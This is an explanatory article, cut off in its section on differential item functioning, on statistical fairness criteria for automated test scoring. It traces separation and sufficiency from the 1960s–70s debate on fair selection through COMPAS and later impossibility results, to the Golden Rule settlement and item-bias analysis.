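# Fairness criteria for automated scoring: separation, sufficiency and differential item functioning

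## What is compared: human ratings, machine scores and true scores

Automated scoring uses a computer program to score test responses such as essays, short answers or recorded speech. The program usually predicts the score that a trained human rater would have given. Universities and employers act on some of these scores, so testing organisations check whether the programs treat different groups of test-takers alike. The common check is whether each group's mean machine score is close to its mean human rating, but this can pass a biased program or flag a fair one. Specialists in educational measurement have therefore looked for better criteria, first in older work on fair selection and biased test questions, and more recently in machine learning. The proposed criteria all involve the same few quantities and differ mainly in which ones the analyst holds fixed.

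### How a scoring program is built

*Digital Module 18*, a training course for test specialists (Lottridge, Burkhardt and Boyer, 2020), describes automated scoring as mimicking human scoring. A testing organisation collects responses to a question, and trained raters score them against a rubric, a written account of what earns each score. Developers convert each response into numbers, called features, and fit a statistical model that predicts the ratings from the features. The fitted model then scores new responses, most of which no person will read. Lottridge and colleagues attribute the spread of automated scoring to its speed and cost. Another attraction is consistency, since a program does not tire and can give the same response the same score every time.

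Automated essay scoring dates from the 1960s. Ellis Page picked 30 variables that a computer could extract from a typed essay, including the number of words, the average sentence length and counts of punctuation marks, and used them in a linear regression to predict the human score (Johnson and McCaffrey, 2023, *Evaluating Fairness of Automated Scoring in Educational Measurement*). They explained about half of the variation in human scores. E-rater, a program from the testing company ETS, was still a linear regression when its developers described it in 2006, but its ten features were closer to what a teacher would recognise as writing quality. They included rates of error in grammar and usage, measures of organisation and vocabulary, and the essay's similarity to essays at each score level. Later systems use far more features, sometimes more than there are test-takers in the sample, or process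 the text with a neural network. *Operational Automatic Scoring of Text Responses* (2024) reports results for ePIRLS, an international computer-based reading assessment, using classifiers built on a pretrained multilingual network. The classifiers agreed well with human scorers on average across languages and countries, with a kappa (chance-corrected agreement) of 0.755, but accuracy varied widely from item to item.

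In all of these systems, the fitting procedure gives weight to any feature that correlates with the ratings, whether or not the rubric mentions it. Essay length is the standard example. Better writers tend to write more, so length predicts human scores. In *Building Better Open-Source Tools to Support Fairness in Automated Scoring*, Madnani, Loukina and colleagues (2017) accept length as a sign of verbal fluency, but add that a longer essay should not get a higher score merely for being longer. If one group of students writes shorter essays of the same quality, a model that relies on length will score that group too low, even if nobody intended it to.

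Johnson and McCaffrey report that computer programs score tens of millions of responses from American school pupils, and that some states have moved to scoring all responses in their school tests this way. The international surveys PISA and PIAAC also use automated scoring, as do the GRE, the GMAT, TOEFL, the Duolingo English Test and the Pearson Test of English.

### Ratings, true scores and reliability

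Human raters disagree, sometimes a good deal. Madnani and colleagues list fatigue, inexperience and the rater's own language background among the causes. *Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems* (Loukina, Madnani and colleagues, 2020) reports that in a public set of school essays that researchers often use to test scoring programs, the correlation between two raters ranges from 0.63 on one group of essays to 0.85 on another. A single rating is a noisy measure of the score a response deserves, so treating it as exact introduces error into a fairness check.

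H is the rating that one rater gives a response, M is the machine score of the same response, and G is the test-taker's group, such as gender, ethnicity or first language. The true score, T, is the average rating the response would get from all the trained raters who might have scored it. Nobody can observe T directly. The name "true score" comes from classical test theory and is a little misleading, because T is only the raters' average judgment. If all the raters mark down a dialect, T includes that penalty.

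The model that connects the two is simple:

H = T + error.

The error averages zero across raters, and analysts assume that it is unrelated to T. Johnson and McCaffrey point out that if raters are assigned to responses at random, the error cannot depend on the test-taker's group either. Human ratings then count as fair relative to T by construction. They say that human ratings must nevertheless be checked for bias before they are used to judge a machine.

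The reliability of a single rating is the share of its variance that comes from true scores:

reliability = var(T) / (var(T) + var(error)).

It equals the squared correlation between H and T, and also the plain correlation between two independent ratings of the same responses.

With only one rating per response, an analyst cannot separate var(T) from var(error). The analyst sees only their sum, var(H), so the ratings might vary because the essays differ or because the raters are erratic. A second rating of each response makes the separation possible. Both raters scored the same response, so subtracting one rating from the other cancels T and leaves only the difference between their errors. Half the average squared difference between the ratings therefore estimates var(error).

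In an invented example, two raters score the same 1,000 essays. They agree exactly on 600, differ by one point on 380 and by two points on 20. The mean squared difference is (380 × 1 + 20 × 4) / 1,000 = 0.46, and the error variance is half of that, 0.23. If the ratings have a variance of 0.92, the true scores have a variance of 0.69 and the reliability is 0.75.

Not every response needs a second rating. Loukina and colleagues found in simulations that the number of double-rated responses matters, not their percentage. They recommend double-rating at least 1,000, drawn at random from all responses, and think 500 may be enough where two raters' scores correlate above 0.65. They also advise spreading the work over many raters, because a severe rater's effect no longer averages out if that rater scores a large block of essays.

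Most tests contain more than one item, and a student may write one good essay and one poor one. Proficiency, written θ (theta), is the ability that the whole test measures. In the simplest model, which Johnson and McCaffrey use, θ is a person's average true score over all the items that could have appeared on the test, and the true score on any one item is θ plus a deviation specific to that person and item. An analyst can match test-takers on T, which describes a single response, or on θ, which describes the person, and the results can differ.

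### How well machine scores track true scores

Developers have usually judged a scoring program by its agreement with observed human ratings. The trouble is that such figures fall when the raters are careless, even if the program stays the same. The proportional reduction in mean squared error, or PRMSE, compares the machine with true scores:

PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared difference between M and T) / var(T).

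A value of 1 means that machine scores reproduce true scores exactly, and 0 means that they do no better than giving every response the average score.

T appears in the formula, but the double ratings again make it possible to estimate PRMSE without observing T. The mean squared difference between M and a human rating includes both the machine's error and the rater's, so subtracting the rater's error variance leaves the machine's. Suppose that in the example above the mean squared difference between machine scores and single ratings is 0.37. Subtracting the rater error variance of 0.23 leaves 0.14, so PRMSE is 1 − 0.14/0.69, or about 0.80. The same calculation against raw ratings gives 1 − 0.37/0.92, or about 0.60, which makes the program look much less accurate than it is.

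Loukina and colleagues show the size of this effect with 10,000 simulated responses whose true scores they had set. They evaluated one program, which accounted for 80 percent of the variance in true scores, against pairs of simulated raters of differing quality. The share of variance it explained in the raters' average score ranged from 0.43 to 0.71, while PRMSE stayed between 0.76 and 0.82. But PRMSE can be badly wrong on small samples. With only 100 double-rated responses and poor raters, some estimates came out near 1.6, which is impossible for a proportion and means the sample is too small.

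Casabianca and colleagues (2023), in *PRMSE for Automated Scores*, note that there is no widely accepted threshold for how high PRMSE should be. A high PRMSE also does not establish fairness, because it averages over all test-takers. In the running example, suppose the program also scores each essay half a point too low for a group making up 2 percent of test-takers. This adds 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005 to the mean squared error and lowers PRMSE by less than 0.01.

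### Independence, separation and sufficiency

A fairness criterion therefore has to include G, and Johnson and McCaffrey take three such criteria from the machine-learning literature. All three describe how M, T and G vary together. Two of them use conditional independence, which is easier to understand with a small table of counts. Suppose a rubric has only two scores, weak and strong, we know the true score of every response, and groups A and B each contribute 200 responses.

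| True score | Group | Machine score: weak | Machine score: strong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | A | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Weak | B | 128 | 32 | 160 |
| Strong | A | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Strong | B | 8 | 32 | 40 |

The program scores 100 of group A's 200 responses as strong, or 50 percent, and 64 of group B's, or 32 percent, so machine score and group are associated. Among responses whose true score is strong, the program scores 80 of 100 in group A and 32 of 40 in group B as strong, which is 80 percent in each group. Among the weak responses, it wrongly scores 20 percent as strong in each group. Once the true score is known, knowing the group does not help predict the machine score, which is what it means for M and G to be conditionally independent given T.

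In the notation below, ⊥ stands for "is independent of" and the vertical bar for "given".

- Independence, M ⊥ G: machine scores have the same distribution in every group.
- Separation, M ⊥ G | T: among responses with the same true score, machine scores have the same distribution in every group.
- Sufficiency, T ⊥ G | M: among responses with the same machine score, true scores have the same distribution in every group.

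The program in the table satisfies separation but fails independence and sufficiency. It fails sufficiency because 80 of the 100 responses it scores as strong in group A are truly strong, compared with only 32 of 64 in group B. Separation protects test-takers by giving them the same chance of each score as anyone else with an equally good response. Sufficiency matters more to the person reading the score, who wants "strong" to mean the same thing whoever wrote the response. When groups differ in their true scores, an imperfect program cannot in general satisfy both criteria. Testing specialists had encountered this conflict in another form by the 1970s. The program would also fail the usual comparison of means, since it scores 32 percent of group B's responses as strong when only 20 percent are.

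Johnson and McCaffrey reject independence for testing because groups may differ in what the test measures. Forcing equal distributions of machine scores would then be unfair to groups with higher levels of it. In the table, the program would have to award group B 100 strong scores to match group A, but group B wrote only 40 strong responses. At least 60 weak responses would have to be scored as strong, compared with 20 in group A. This argument justifies unequal scores only where the true scores differ, and the true score T comes from human raters. Machine scores could therefore satisfy separation and still reproduce a gap that the raters created.

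Johnson and McCaffrey consider both separation and sufficiency reasonable definitions of fairness, and the tests they develop are for separation. Both criteria apply to whole distributions, not just averages. A program whose errors average zero in both groups but vary more in one violates separation, and comparing group means will not reveal this, even after matching on the true score.

The criteria also change with the level at which one applies them. Replacing T with θ gives M ⊥ G | θ, the condition tested in differential item functioning (DIF) analysis, the standard way to check test questions for bias. Johnson and McCaffrey show that a program can fail separation and sufficiency on a single item and still be fair in this sense. This might happen when the features capture only part of what the raters judge. The part they miss can still reflect overall writing ability, and so differ between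 groups, even if group membership affects the score only through ability.

### Statistical bias and the wider meaning of fairness

This is fairness in a narrow sense. Johnson and McCaffrey call their target differential prediction bias, which occurs when a group's machine scores are higher or lower than its true scores on the item would predict. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the profession's reference document, define fairness more broadly. The American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) publish them jointly. The 2014 edition treats fairness as a matter of validity and defines it as "responsiveness to individual characteristics and testing context" so that scores support valid interpretations for their intended uses. *Realizing fairness through accessibility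 for all test takers and for specific groups* (2025), a chapter in the field's main handbook, lists the four views of fairness that the *Standards* combine: absence of measurement bias, equitable treatment during testing, access to the abilities being measured, and valid interpretation and use of each individual's score.

A scoring program can satisfy separation while the test fails on these other counts. Suppose a student with a motor impairment has to type an essay without suitable equipment and produces half a page. Raters and the machine both give it a low score, and comparing M with T will not detect a problem, because the harm was done before there was a response to score. Unequal schooling works in a similar way. Johnson and McCaffrey acknowledge this and want statistical tests to be accompanied by a review of the features, the training sample, the raters and the consequences for test-takers.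 Outsiders may find such a review hard to carry out. NCME's *Testing Standards* page lists the tension between proprietary algorithms and test users' need to evaluate them as a major technology issue in the 2014 revision, with essay scoring as an example.

The 2014 edition of the *Standards* is still current. AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) announced the panel preparing its successor, and the programme for NCME's *2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) includes an April 10 joint session on the revised foundations chapters. At a companion session, AERA and NCME presented the major proposed changes to the operations chapters, which cover scoring, and asked members for reactions.

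## Rival definitions of a fair test, 1968 to 1976, and their return in machine learning

The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed discrimination by larger employers and by universities that received federal money, and the tests they used to choose applicants immediately came under scrutiny. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the resulting research. Between 1966 and 1976, testing specialists proposed more than a dozen definitions of a fair test. Several contradicted one another, the specialists never agreed on how to choose among them, and the work largely stopped. From about 2011, computer scientists arrived at many of the same definitions and ran into the same contradictions.

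Most of the early definitions concern selection. A college has an applicant's test score, X, and wants to predict a later outcome, Y, such as first-year grades, which testing specialists call the criterion. The same algebra covers automated scoring if the machine score M replaces X and the true score T replaces Y. An important practical difference is that a college never learns what grades its rejected applicants would have earned, whereas a testing organisation can ask raters to score any response.

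### One regression line for everyone

T. Anne Cleary of ETS gave the first quantitative definition of test bias in *Test Bias* (1966), and a journal version of her study followed in 1968. She called a test biased for a group if predictions based on it are consistently too high or too low for that group's members. An analyst checks this by fitting one regression line that predicts grades from test scores for all students together, then looking at the errors in each group. Suppose that students with a score of 500 average a grade of 2.4 in one group and 2.7 in another. A single line must be wrong for at least one group, and if it predicts 2.4 for that score, its prediction is too low for the second group. If each group's own line coincides with the common one, the test is unbiased in Cleary's sense, even if the groups' average scores are far apart.

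Cleary tried this on the Scholastic Aptitude Test (SAT) at three racially integrated colleges, and had trouble finding enough Black students to study. College staff tended to overestimate how many they had, and most colleges kept no record of race. The first college was a state-supported institution in the east with about 5,000 male students. Two people independently classified students by race from their identification photographs, a third settled disagreements, and Cleary checked the result against a list from the NAACP, the civil rights organisation. She compared the Black students there with a random sample of white students, and also with white students matched on curriculum and year, in case the groups were taking different courses. The second college, also in the east, had 148 Black students among about 10,000.

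The regression lines did not differ significantly at the two eastern colleges. They did at the third, in the southwest, where the common line predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned. Cleary concluded that the SAT was slightly biased in their favour there, and warned against generalising from three colleges. With so few Black students, finding no significant difference at the other two is weak evidence that none existed. According to Hutchinson and Mitchell, later and larger studies also found that the SAT overpredicted Black students' grades.

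All of this assumes that the grades are fair. If professors mark one group too harshly, a test that predicts those grades accurately will pass Cleary's check and carry the same bias into admissions. Robert Thorndike, who published the best-known reply in 1971, objected that the discussion had assumed a perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased criterion. Automated scoring has the same weakness, because T is only the average judgment of human raters.

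### Three ways to fill the same 100 places

Thorndike also thought that a shared regression line was the wrong thing to ask for. Fairness, in his view, depended on how an institution used the scores, and he proposed a rule for setting the cut score. If half of group A and 80 percent of group B would succeed, then the fractions admitted from the two groups should stand in the ratio 50 to 80. Formally, this quantity should be the same in every group:

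P(X ≥ cut score) / P(Y ≥ pass mark).

The pass mark is the lowest grade that counts as success, and the cut score may differ between groups.

Two more proposals came in 1973. Nancy Cole, then at the American College Testing Program, started from the applicants who would succeed if admitted, and asked that they have the same chance of admission whatever their group. She called this equal opportunity:

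P(X ≥ cut score | Y ≥ pass mark) is the same in every group.

Robert Linn examined the reverse conditional probability, P(Y ≥ pass mark | X ≥ cut score), which is the success rate among those admitted. He described equal success rates across groups as a possible criterion but did not recommend it.

A calculation in Cole's *Bias in Selection* shows how much the choice of definition matters. A college has 100 places, 100 minority applicants and 400 majority applicants. The minority group's test scores average one standard deviation lower than the majority group's. If admitted, half of the majority applicants and 31 percent of the minority applicants would succeed. One regression line fits both groups, so the test is unbiased by Cleary's definition.

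If the college admits the applicants with the highest predicted grades, using one cut score for everybody, it takes 4.5 percent of the minority applicants and 23.9 percent of the majority. Under Thorndike's rule it takes 13.3 and 21.6 percent, and under Cole's, 16.4 and 20.9 percent. With the same test, applicants and number of places, Cole's rule admits about 3.6 times as many minority students as the single cut score.

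The single cut score has this effect because the test is a mediocre predictor, with a correlation of 0.5 between score and outcome. Many capable applicants in both groups have modest scores. In the minority group, whose average score is one standard deviation lower, most capable applicants fall below the cut. On Cole's assumptions, an applicant who would succeed has about a 10 percent chance of admission in the minority group and about a 37 percent chance in the majority group, whereas Cole's rule sets both at 32 percent.

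Her complaint is stronger where the test predicts poorly for one group. That group's regression line is then nearly flat, so even its best scorers have predicted grades close to the group average, and few of them reach the cut. In another of Cole's cases, 15.9 percent of the minority applicants could succeed, but a college that chose the applicants with the highest predicted grades would admit none of them. Her own rule would admit 17 percent of the group, but the success rate among admitted students would fall from 81 to 75 percent. Cole thought an institution, especially a public one, should bear the consequences of its poor predictor, though students who are admitted and then fail bear some of them too.

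Robert Guion, a psychologist who wrote on employment tests, objected in 1966 to hiring in which people with equal chances of success on the job have unequal chances of being hired. In 1971 Hillel Einhorn and Alan Bass turned this objection into a procedure in which an employer sets a minimum chance of success, say 70 percent, and hires from each group down to the score that gives that chance. In Cole's first example, this procedure selects the same people as choosing those with the highest predicted grades. The two methods select different people if actual performance varies more widely around predicted performance in one group, because the same prediction then carries a different risk of failure in each group.

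Thorndike's rule has two defects that the others avoid or share only in part. It constrains how many people a college admits from each group but not which ones, so a college could comply by drawing lots within each group. It also depends heavily on the pass mark. *A Note on the Determination of “Acceptable” Performance in Thorndike’s Standard* proves that, under the usual assumptions about how scores and performance are distributed, a suitable pass mark can make any disparity in selection meet the standard. In Cole's first example, the minority group's success rate is 0.62 of the majority's. Raising the pass mark by one standard deviation lowers the ratio to 0.42, and lowering it by the same amount raises the ratio to 0.82. For the same applicants, the "fair" number of minority admissions is nearly twice as high under the lower mark as under the higher one.

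### Darlington's four correlations

Cleary wrote about regression lines and Thorndike about proportions, which made their definitions of fairness hard to compare. In 1971, Richard Darlington expressed each definition as a required value of r(G,X), the correlation between group membership and test score. The table gives these values when the correlation between group and criterion, r(G,Y), is 0.3 and the correlation between test and criterion, r(X,Y), is 0.6. It also lists the modern criterion that Hutchinson and Mitchell match to each condition.

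| Darlington's condition | Required r(G,X) | Value in the example | Modern counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cleary) | r(G,Y) / r(X,Y) | 0.50 | Sufficiency |
| 2 (Thorndike) | r(G,Y) | 0.30 | None |
| 3 | r(G,Y) × r(X,Y) | 0.18 | Separation |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | Independence |

The first and third conditions come from partial correlation, which measures how two variables go together once a third is held constant. The partial correlation of G and Y given X is zero when

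r(G,Y) − r(G,X) × r(X,Y) = 0,

and solving for r(G,X) gives condition 1. The errors made in predicting grades from test scores are then uncorrelated with group, as Cleary required. Exchanging X and Y gives condition 3, under which group has no further connection with the test score once the criterion is known. Cole noted that her equal opportunity rule satisfies condition 3, and so supplies a separate reason for it.

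With two groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.3 between group and criterion means that the groups' average grades differ by 0.6 standard deviations. Under condition 1, the difference in test scores must account for this whole gap. Each standard deviation on the test predicts only 0.6 of a standard deviation in grades, so the groups must differ by a full standard deviation on the test. Condition 3 instead uses grades to predict test scores. Students who differ by one standard deviation in grades differ on average by 0.6 on the test, so a gap of 0.6 in grades should produce a gap of only 0.36 on the test. A test on which the groups differ by one standard deviation would therefore be fair under condition 1 and badly biased under condition 3.

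Conditions 1 and 3 agree only when r(G,Y) / r(X,Y) = r(G,Y) × r(X,Y), which rearranges to

r(G,Y) × (1 − r(X,Y)²) = 0.

Conditions 1 and 3 agree only if the groups do not differ on the criterion or the test predicts it perfectly. The correlation required by condition 2 is the geometric mean of the correlations required by the other two (0.30 is the square root of 0.50 × 0.18), so it lies between them and matches them when they are equal. With a perfect test, the first three conditions all require a correlation of 0.30 in this example, but condition 4 still requires zero. All four agree only if the groups have the same average on the criterion.

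A less accurate test pulls conditions 1 and 3 further apart. If r(X,Y) falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the values they require for r(G,X) become 0.75 and 0.12. Cleary's definition therefore requires a larger group difference when the test is less accurate, which is an uncomfortable property in a definition of fairness. If r(X,Y) is below 0.3, no test can meet the definition, because r(G,X) would have to exceed 1. For a good scoring program, with a correlation of 0.9 between machine scores and true scores and the same 0.3 between group and true score, the first three conditions require 0.33, 0.30 and 0.27. Greater accuracy brings the required values closer together, though a large testing programme could still detect a difference of that size.

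Correlations measure only straight-line relationships. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that condition 1 is equivalent to sufficiency, and condition 3 to separation, only when all the variables follow a joint normal distribution, which a two-category variable such as group cannot do exactly. A scoring program that is right on average in both groups but makes larger errors in one can satisfy condition 3 and still violate separation.

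Darlington defended condition 3 with a causal argument that ability affects test performance, so group should affect the score only through ability. John Hunter and Frank Schmidt objected in 1976 that the criterion is usually a stand-in for ability, such as grades four years later, which cannot have caused an entrance score. This is a good objection in admissions, but it has less force in automated scoring, where the raters and the machine judge the same finished essay and the true score describes that essay rather than the writer's later performance.

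Darlington rejected all four conditions. He thought Thorndike's was a compromise that might satisfy nobody, and that an institution should instead state openly how much it values admitting members of a particular group. If it sets that value at k, it treats a minority applicant with predicted performance Y as equal to a majority applicant with predicted performance Y + k. If k is zero, it selects by predicted grades alone. The institution has to choose k itself, but it can use statistics to work out the consequences of a given choice. In Cole's first example, a k of half a standard deviation leads the college to admit 20 percent of each group.

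### Petersen and Novick's critique

In March 1976 the *Journal of Educational Measurement* gave a whole issue to the subject. In the lead article, Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick examined the rival rules together. One of their tests was to restate a rule in terms of the people it rejects. Thorndike's rule compares the fraction admitted with the fraction who would succeed. It is as reasonable to compare the fraction rejected with the fraction who would fail, and a rule that is fair by the first comparison should also be fair by the second.

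Thorndike's rule equalizes the ratio of applicants admitted to applicants who would succeed, but this usually does not equalize the ratio of applicants rejected to applicants who would fail. In Cole's example, the first ratio is 0.43 in both groups. Among minority applicants, the college rejects 87 percent and 69 percent would fail, a ratio of 1.25. Among majority applicants, it rejects 78 percent and 50 percent would fail, a ratio of 1.57. By this second measure, the rule appears to disadvantage the majority group.

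A little algebra explains why. Let b be the fraction of a group that would succeed, and suppose the college admits a fraction cb and rejects a fraction d(1 − b), with the same c and d for every group. The two fractions must add up to 1, so

cb + d(1 − b) = 1.

If this holds for two different values of b, then c and d must both equal 1. The college must then admit exactly as many people from each group as would succeed, which it cannot do in Cole's example, where there are 231 capable applicants and 100 places.

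Petersen and Novick added a second condition to both Cole's rule and Linn's. Cole's rule required equal admission rates across groups for applicants who would succeed, and they added equal rejection rates for those who would fail. For a yes-or-no decision, these two conditions together are separation. Linn's rule required equal success rates among those admitted, and they added equal failure rates among those rejected. Together, these are sufficiency. Both of the main criteria in the current debate were therefore in print by 1976.

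Petersen and Novick recommended neither, because they thought each could hold only in unusual circumstances. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that they wrongly believed equal error rates require equal base rates, meaning that the same fraction of each group would succeed. The two-score essay program in the previous section had equal error rates in both groups, although half of group A's responses were strong and only a fifth of group B's.

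This slip does not affect their wider argument. They wrote that rules based on parity between groups could end up authorizing the discrimination those rules were meant to cure. They wanted institutions to assign a value to each possible outcome, including the social value of reducing disadvantage, and choose the policy with the highest expected value. Linn also wrote that year that each model of fairness had values built into it and that people should argue about those values directly. This was sound advice, but it gave a testing company nothing it could compute and report. Research on definitions of fair selection almost stopped. In 2001, Cole and her colleague Michael Zieky wrote that this research had produced no generally accepted method for deciding whether a test is fair.

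### The same conflict in machine learning

The argument restarted in 2016 over COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) summarises the dispute. The news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the program had labelled Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the developer, replied that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate. Both claims could be true, because ProPublica was describing a failure of separation and Northpointe was defending sufficiency.

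In the same year Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro proposed equality of opportunity, a criterion that requires equal true positive rates. This means that people with the good outcome are equally likely to get a positive decision whatever their group. Cole had proposed the same rule in 1973 under almost the same name. Hardt and colleagues' stricter criterion, equalized odds, also requires equal false positive rates. It matches the pair of conditions that Petersen and Novick had built from Cole's rule.

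Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, and separately Alexandra Chouldechova, then proved that an imperfect prediction cannot have both equal error rates and equal predictive values across groups with different base rates, so COMPAS could not have satisfied both sides. An invented pass/fail examination shows the conflict. Each group has 1,000 candidates, of whom 500 are competent in group A and 320 in group B. The first column of figures gives group A's results. The other two give the results group B would need to match group A's error rates or its predictive values.

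| | Group A | Group B, same error rates | Group B, same predictive values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competent, pass | 400 | 256 | 160 |
| Competent, fail | 100 | 64 | 160 |
| Not competent, pass | 100 | 136 | 40 |
| Not competent, fail | 400 | 544 | 640 |
| Competent candidates who pass | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Incompetent candidates who pass | 20% | 20% | 6% |
| Passing candidates who are competent | 80% | 65% | 80% |
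| Failing candidates who are competent | 20% | 11% | 20% |

If error rates are equal, an employer can be less confident that a candidate who passes is competent when that candidate is from group B. Making predictive values equal instead gives a competent candidate from group B a 50 percent chance of passing rather than 80 percent.

If two groups have the same error rates but different proportions of competent candidates, the proportions among those who pass will also differ, unless the examination passes every competent candidate and no others. Among candidates who pass, the odds of being competent equal the odds in the whole group multiplied by the ratio of the competent candidates' pass rate to the others' pass rate. That ratio is 80/20, or 4, wherever error rates are the same as in group A. Group A starts with odds of 500 to 500 and ends at 4 to 1, so 80 percent of those who pass are competent.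 Group B starts with odds of 320 to 680, or 0.47, and ends at 1.88, so 65 percent are.

Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem covers scores as well as decisions. Take a score between 0 and 1 that is calibrated in each group, meaning that of the people who score 0.7, 70 percent succeed. Suppose also that people who succeed have the same average score, s, in both groups, and that people who fail have the same average, f. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, b, so

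b = bs + (1 − b)f.

If this is true for two different base rates, then s must be 1 and f must be 0. Everyone who succeeds scores 1 and everyone who fails scores 0, so the prediction is perfect.

Smola and Smola extend the result to every pair of the three criteria, again for a yes-or-no outcome and groups with different base rates. No score can satisfy both independence and sufficiency. Under sufficiency, a given score implies the same success rate in both groups, so if their score distributions were also identical, their base rates would have to be equal. A score that satisfies both independence and separation carries no information about the outcome. Only a score that predicts the outcome perfectly satisfies both separation and sufficiency. These theorems do not apply directly to essay scoring, because true essay scores take many values, but Darlington's algebra leads to the same conflict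 in terms of correlations.

Their main theorem is broader and holds even when base rates are equal. It concerns criteria that compare the average of some quantity in two groups, such as the proportion above a cut score. Smola and Smola prove that if the groups' data differ in any way, an algorithm that satisfies every criterion on a finite list always violates another criterion of this kind. They represent each group's data as a point in a space of very many dimensions and draw an arrow from one point to the other. Each criterion measures how far the arrow extends in one direction, and it is satisfied when that distance is zero. If the arrow extends in none of the listed directions, it must extend in another, because it has some length. Adding well-chosen criteria shrinks the worst difference that can remain but never reduces it to zero.

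This is too broad a definition of unfairness for testing, because two groups of students may write differently in ways that a rubric properly rewards, and under the theorem any such difference would violate some criterion. The theorem is more useful as a warning about audits, since equal error rates at a few cut scores do not establish separation for a score on a continuous scale. The paper also has a result about the obvious remedy of removing information about group from the features. If base rates differ, features that reveal nothing about group, either overall or among people with the same outcome, cannot predict the outcome. Partial removal is possible, but the loss of predictive power grows with the difference in base rates.

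### What a cut score does to each criterion

Test scores often lead to a decision, such as pass or fail, and a criterion that holds for the scores may not hold for the decision. Benger and Ligett (2026) explain in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* that separation and independence still hold after a common cut score is applied, but sufficiency generally does not.

Separation in the scores carries over to pass/fail decisions. If equally good responses have the same distribution of machine scores in both groups, the same fraction of them lies above any cut score. Sufficiency may not carry over, because it applies to each score separately and a pass combines many scores. Suppose that in both groups, 70 percent of people who score 6 are competent, as are 95 percent of those who score 9. If the cut is at 6, and passing candidates mostly scored 6 in one group and 9 in the other, the share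 of passing candidates who are competent differs between the groups, even though each score means the same in both.

Cole's first example has this property, although she did not use it for that purpose. A given test score implies the same chance of success in both groups, so the scores satisfy sufficiency. With a single cut score, about 74 percent of admitted minority applicants and 76 percent of admitted majority applicants would succeed, but among rejected applicants the figures are about 29 and 42 percent. Rejection is therefore much stronger evidence against a minority applicant than against a majority applicant, which is not true of any individual test score.

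Benger and Ligett give a method for restoring sufficiency to decisions when scores take a limited number of values and are calibrated within each group. It finds the most accurate decisions that satisfy the criterion, but it requires each person's group membership and may have to decide some cases at random. A testing organisation would struggle to defend giving two candidates with the same score different results because of their group or because of chance. In 1981 the US Employment Service began a related use of group membership, reporting applicants' scores as percentiles within their own ethnic group, and the Civil Rights Act of 1991 banned it. Thorndike's and Cole's rules raise a similar difficulty because they usually require a different cut score for each group.

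Automated scoring involves something like a cut score even when nobody passes or fails, because many programs compute a decimal score and round it to a point on the rubric, so that everything between 3.5 and 4.5 becomes a 4. If the unrounded scores satisfy separation, so do the rounded scores and any later decisions based on them alone. Sufficiency can be lost in the rounding or in the later decisions. The supplier of a scoring program often does not know where a university or an employer will set its cut score. It can still check separation once for all of them, but checking its own scores for sufficiency would not test each user's decisions.

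## From raw differences to differential item functioning, 1984 to 1993

As research on fair selection died down, a lawsuit turned attention from whole tests to single questions. In 1976 the Golden Rule Insurance Company and several Black individuals sued ETS and the head of the Illinois insurance department over the licensing exam ETS produced for insurance agents. They argued that the exam was unrelated to the job and discriminated against Black candidates. The two sides settled in November 1984. The settlement relied on raw differences between groups, and the main objection to it is also why testing specialists now match test-takers before comparing them.

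### The Golden Rule settlement

Toch (1984), in *Test Organization, Insurance Firm Settle Bias Suit*, reports the terms of the settlement. ETS had to sort its Illinois questions into two classes. A question was preferred if at least 40 percent of Black candidates, of white candidates and of all candidates answered it correctly, and if the Black and white rates differed by less than 15 percentage points. ETS had to build new versions of the examination from preferred questions as long as it had enough of them. It also had to publish results by race in each year of the seven-year agreement. It paid no damages and admitted no fault. Golden Rule had at first wanted ETS to remove every question that missed this standard.

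ETS's general counsel, Stanford von Mayrhauser, expected the change to have little effect because ETS estimated that the "overwhelming majority" of its questions already met the standard. He also called it "an unwarranted inferential leap" to conclude from a difference in performance that a test was biased. In 1987 ETS's president, Gregory Anrig, publicly called the settlement a mistake.

A raw difference between groups can combine the effect of a flaw in the question with a real difference in what the groups know. Suppose that 70 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B have prepared well for an exam, perhaps because group B had less access to training. None of the three invented questions in the table is biased, because equally prepared candidates from either group do equally well on each.

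| Question | Correct, well prepared | Correct, poorly prepared | Correct, group A | Correct, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 25% | 74% | 46% | 28 points |
| 2 | 80% | 40% | 68% | 52% | 16 points |
| 3 | 65% | 55% | 62% | 58% | 4 points |

Only question 3 belongs to the preferred class, and it is the worst of the three at distinguishing prepared candidates from unprepared ones. A test built from such questions would have smaller group differences because it measured preparation less well. The raw comparison can also miss a biased question. If question 2 were 10 points harder for group B at each level of preparation, but group B were the better prepared group, 58 percent of group B would answer it correctly, compared with 52 percent of group A.

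Martin Shapiro, the psychologist who helped design the settlement for Golden Rule, told Toch that there was no plausible reason to prefer a question with a large gap to one with a small gap if both had the same content and difficulty. The three questions in the table are equally difficult, since 60 percent of candidates answer each one correctly when the groups are the same size, but an examiner would have good reason to prefer the first. Shapiro's argument is stronger for questions that separate strong and weak candidates equally well, but the settlement did not require ETS to check that.

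In *Test Construction Manipulating Score Differences Between Black and White Examinees*, ETS researchers Hackett, Holland and colleagues (1987) also assembled test forms that made the difference in average scores as large or as small as they could. They gave these forms and ordinary ones to random samples of test-takers. Their results suggest that choosing questions can change the gap, but a developer who shrinks it this way still has to find out whether the discarded questions were unfair.

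### Comparing people of equal proficiency

Differential item functioning, or DIF, is a difference in performance on an item between groups of equal proficiency. Analysts usually compare a focal group, the one whose treatment concerns them, with a reference group. Let U be the score on one item. If the item is simply right or wrong, it has DIF when, at some level of proficiency θ,

P(U = 1 | θ, focal) ≠ P(U = 1 | θ, reference).

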